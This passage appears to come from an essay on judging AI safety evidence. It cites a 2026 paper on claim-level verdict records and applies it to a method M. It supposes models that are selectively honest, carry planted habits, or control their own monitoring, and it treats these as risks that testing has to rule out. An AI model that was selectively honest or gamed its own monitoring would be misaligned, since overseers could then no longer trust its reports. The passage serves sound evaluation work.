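The team should keep these verdicts separate for each part of the adviser's advice. *Artifact-Centered Claim-Aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (Yin, Du and colleagues, 2026) proposes a format for doing this, in which every claim links to its evidence and has a verdict such as supported, unsupported, contradicted or in need of human review. If a later result overturns a verdict, the record keeps both the old verdict and the new one. The format can't make a verdict correct, but it keeps strong evidence for one claim from counting as support for another in the same report.

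For M, the team might record "reduces lying on the new test" and "removes planted habits" as supported. The team should judge "keeps the model honest when it controls its own monitoring" separately, by asking whether any test it has run would probably have come out differently if M made the model selectively honest. If nobody can name such a test, the team should mark the claim as unsupported, however many other predictions came true, and plan the release with about as much doubt about selective honesty as it had before it asked the adviser.
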